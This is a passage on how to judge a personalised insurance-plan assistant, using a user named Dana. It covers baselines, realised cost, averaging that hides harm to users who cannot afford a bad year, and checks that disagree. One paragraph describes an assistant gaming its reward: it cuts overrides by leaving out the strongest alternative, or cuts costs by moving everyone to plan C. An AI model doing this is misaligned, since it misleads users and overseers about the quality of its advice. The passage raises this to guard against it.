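Agreement with later choices should also be compared with a baseline. If 60% of similar users choose A, an assistant that picks A for everyone will agree with 60% of them without using any information about individuals. A personalised assistant that reaches 70% has learned something about individual users, but it beats that baseline by only 10 percentage points. The new offers also shouldn't show which plan Dana has now, or she may just renew it.

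Realised cost is the most objective of the four checks, but it can easily lead to the wrong conclusion about a single user. In nine years out of ten, plan A will look like a $1,400 mistake, even if it was the right pick for someone who can't pay a large bill.

Averaging costs over many users evens out luck, but it can hide the harm to people who can't afford a bad year, because plan C is cheaper on average even for them. The company should also count the users who receive bills they can't pay.

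Each check also becomes less reliable if the company rewards the assistant for doing well on it. An assistant could reduce overrides by leaving out the strongest alternative, or reduce average costs by moving everyone to plan C. The company should keep at least one check out of training, so the assistant never learns to satisfy it.

The four checks will sometimes disagree. Suppose Dana keeps plan A, has a healthy year, rates the plan 8 in December and then chooses C for the next year. The assistant may have overestimated how much she values her doctor, or the healthy year may have made her forget the risk. The assistant can ask whether she could now pay a $10,400 bill. If her savings have grown to $15,000, C may be a sensible choice this time, and A may still have been the right pick a year ago.
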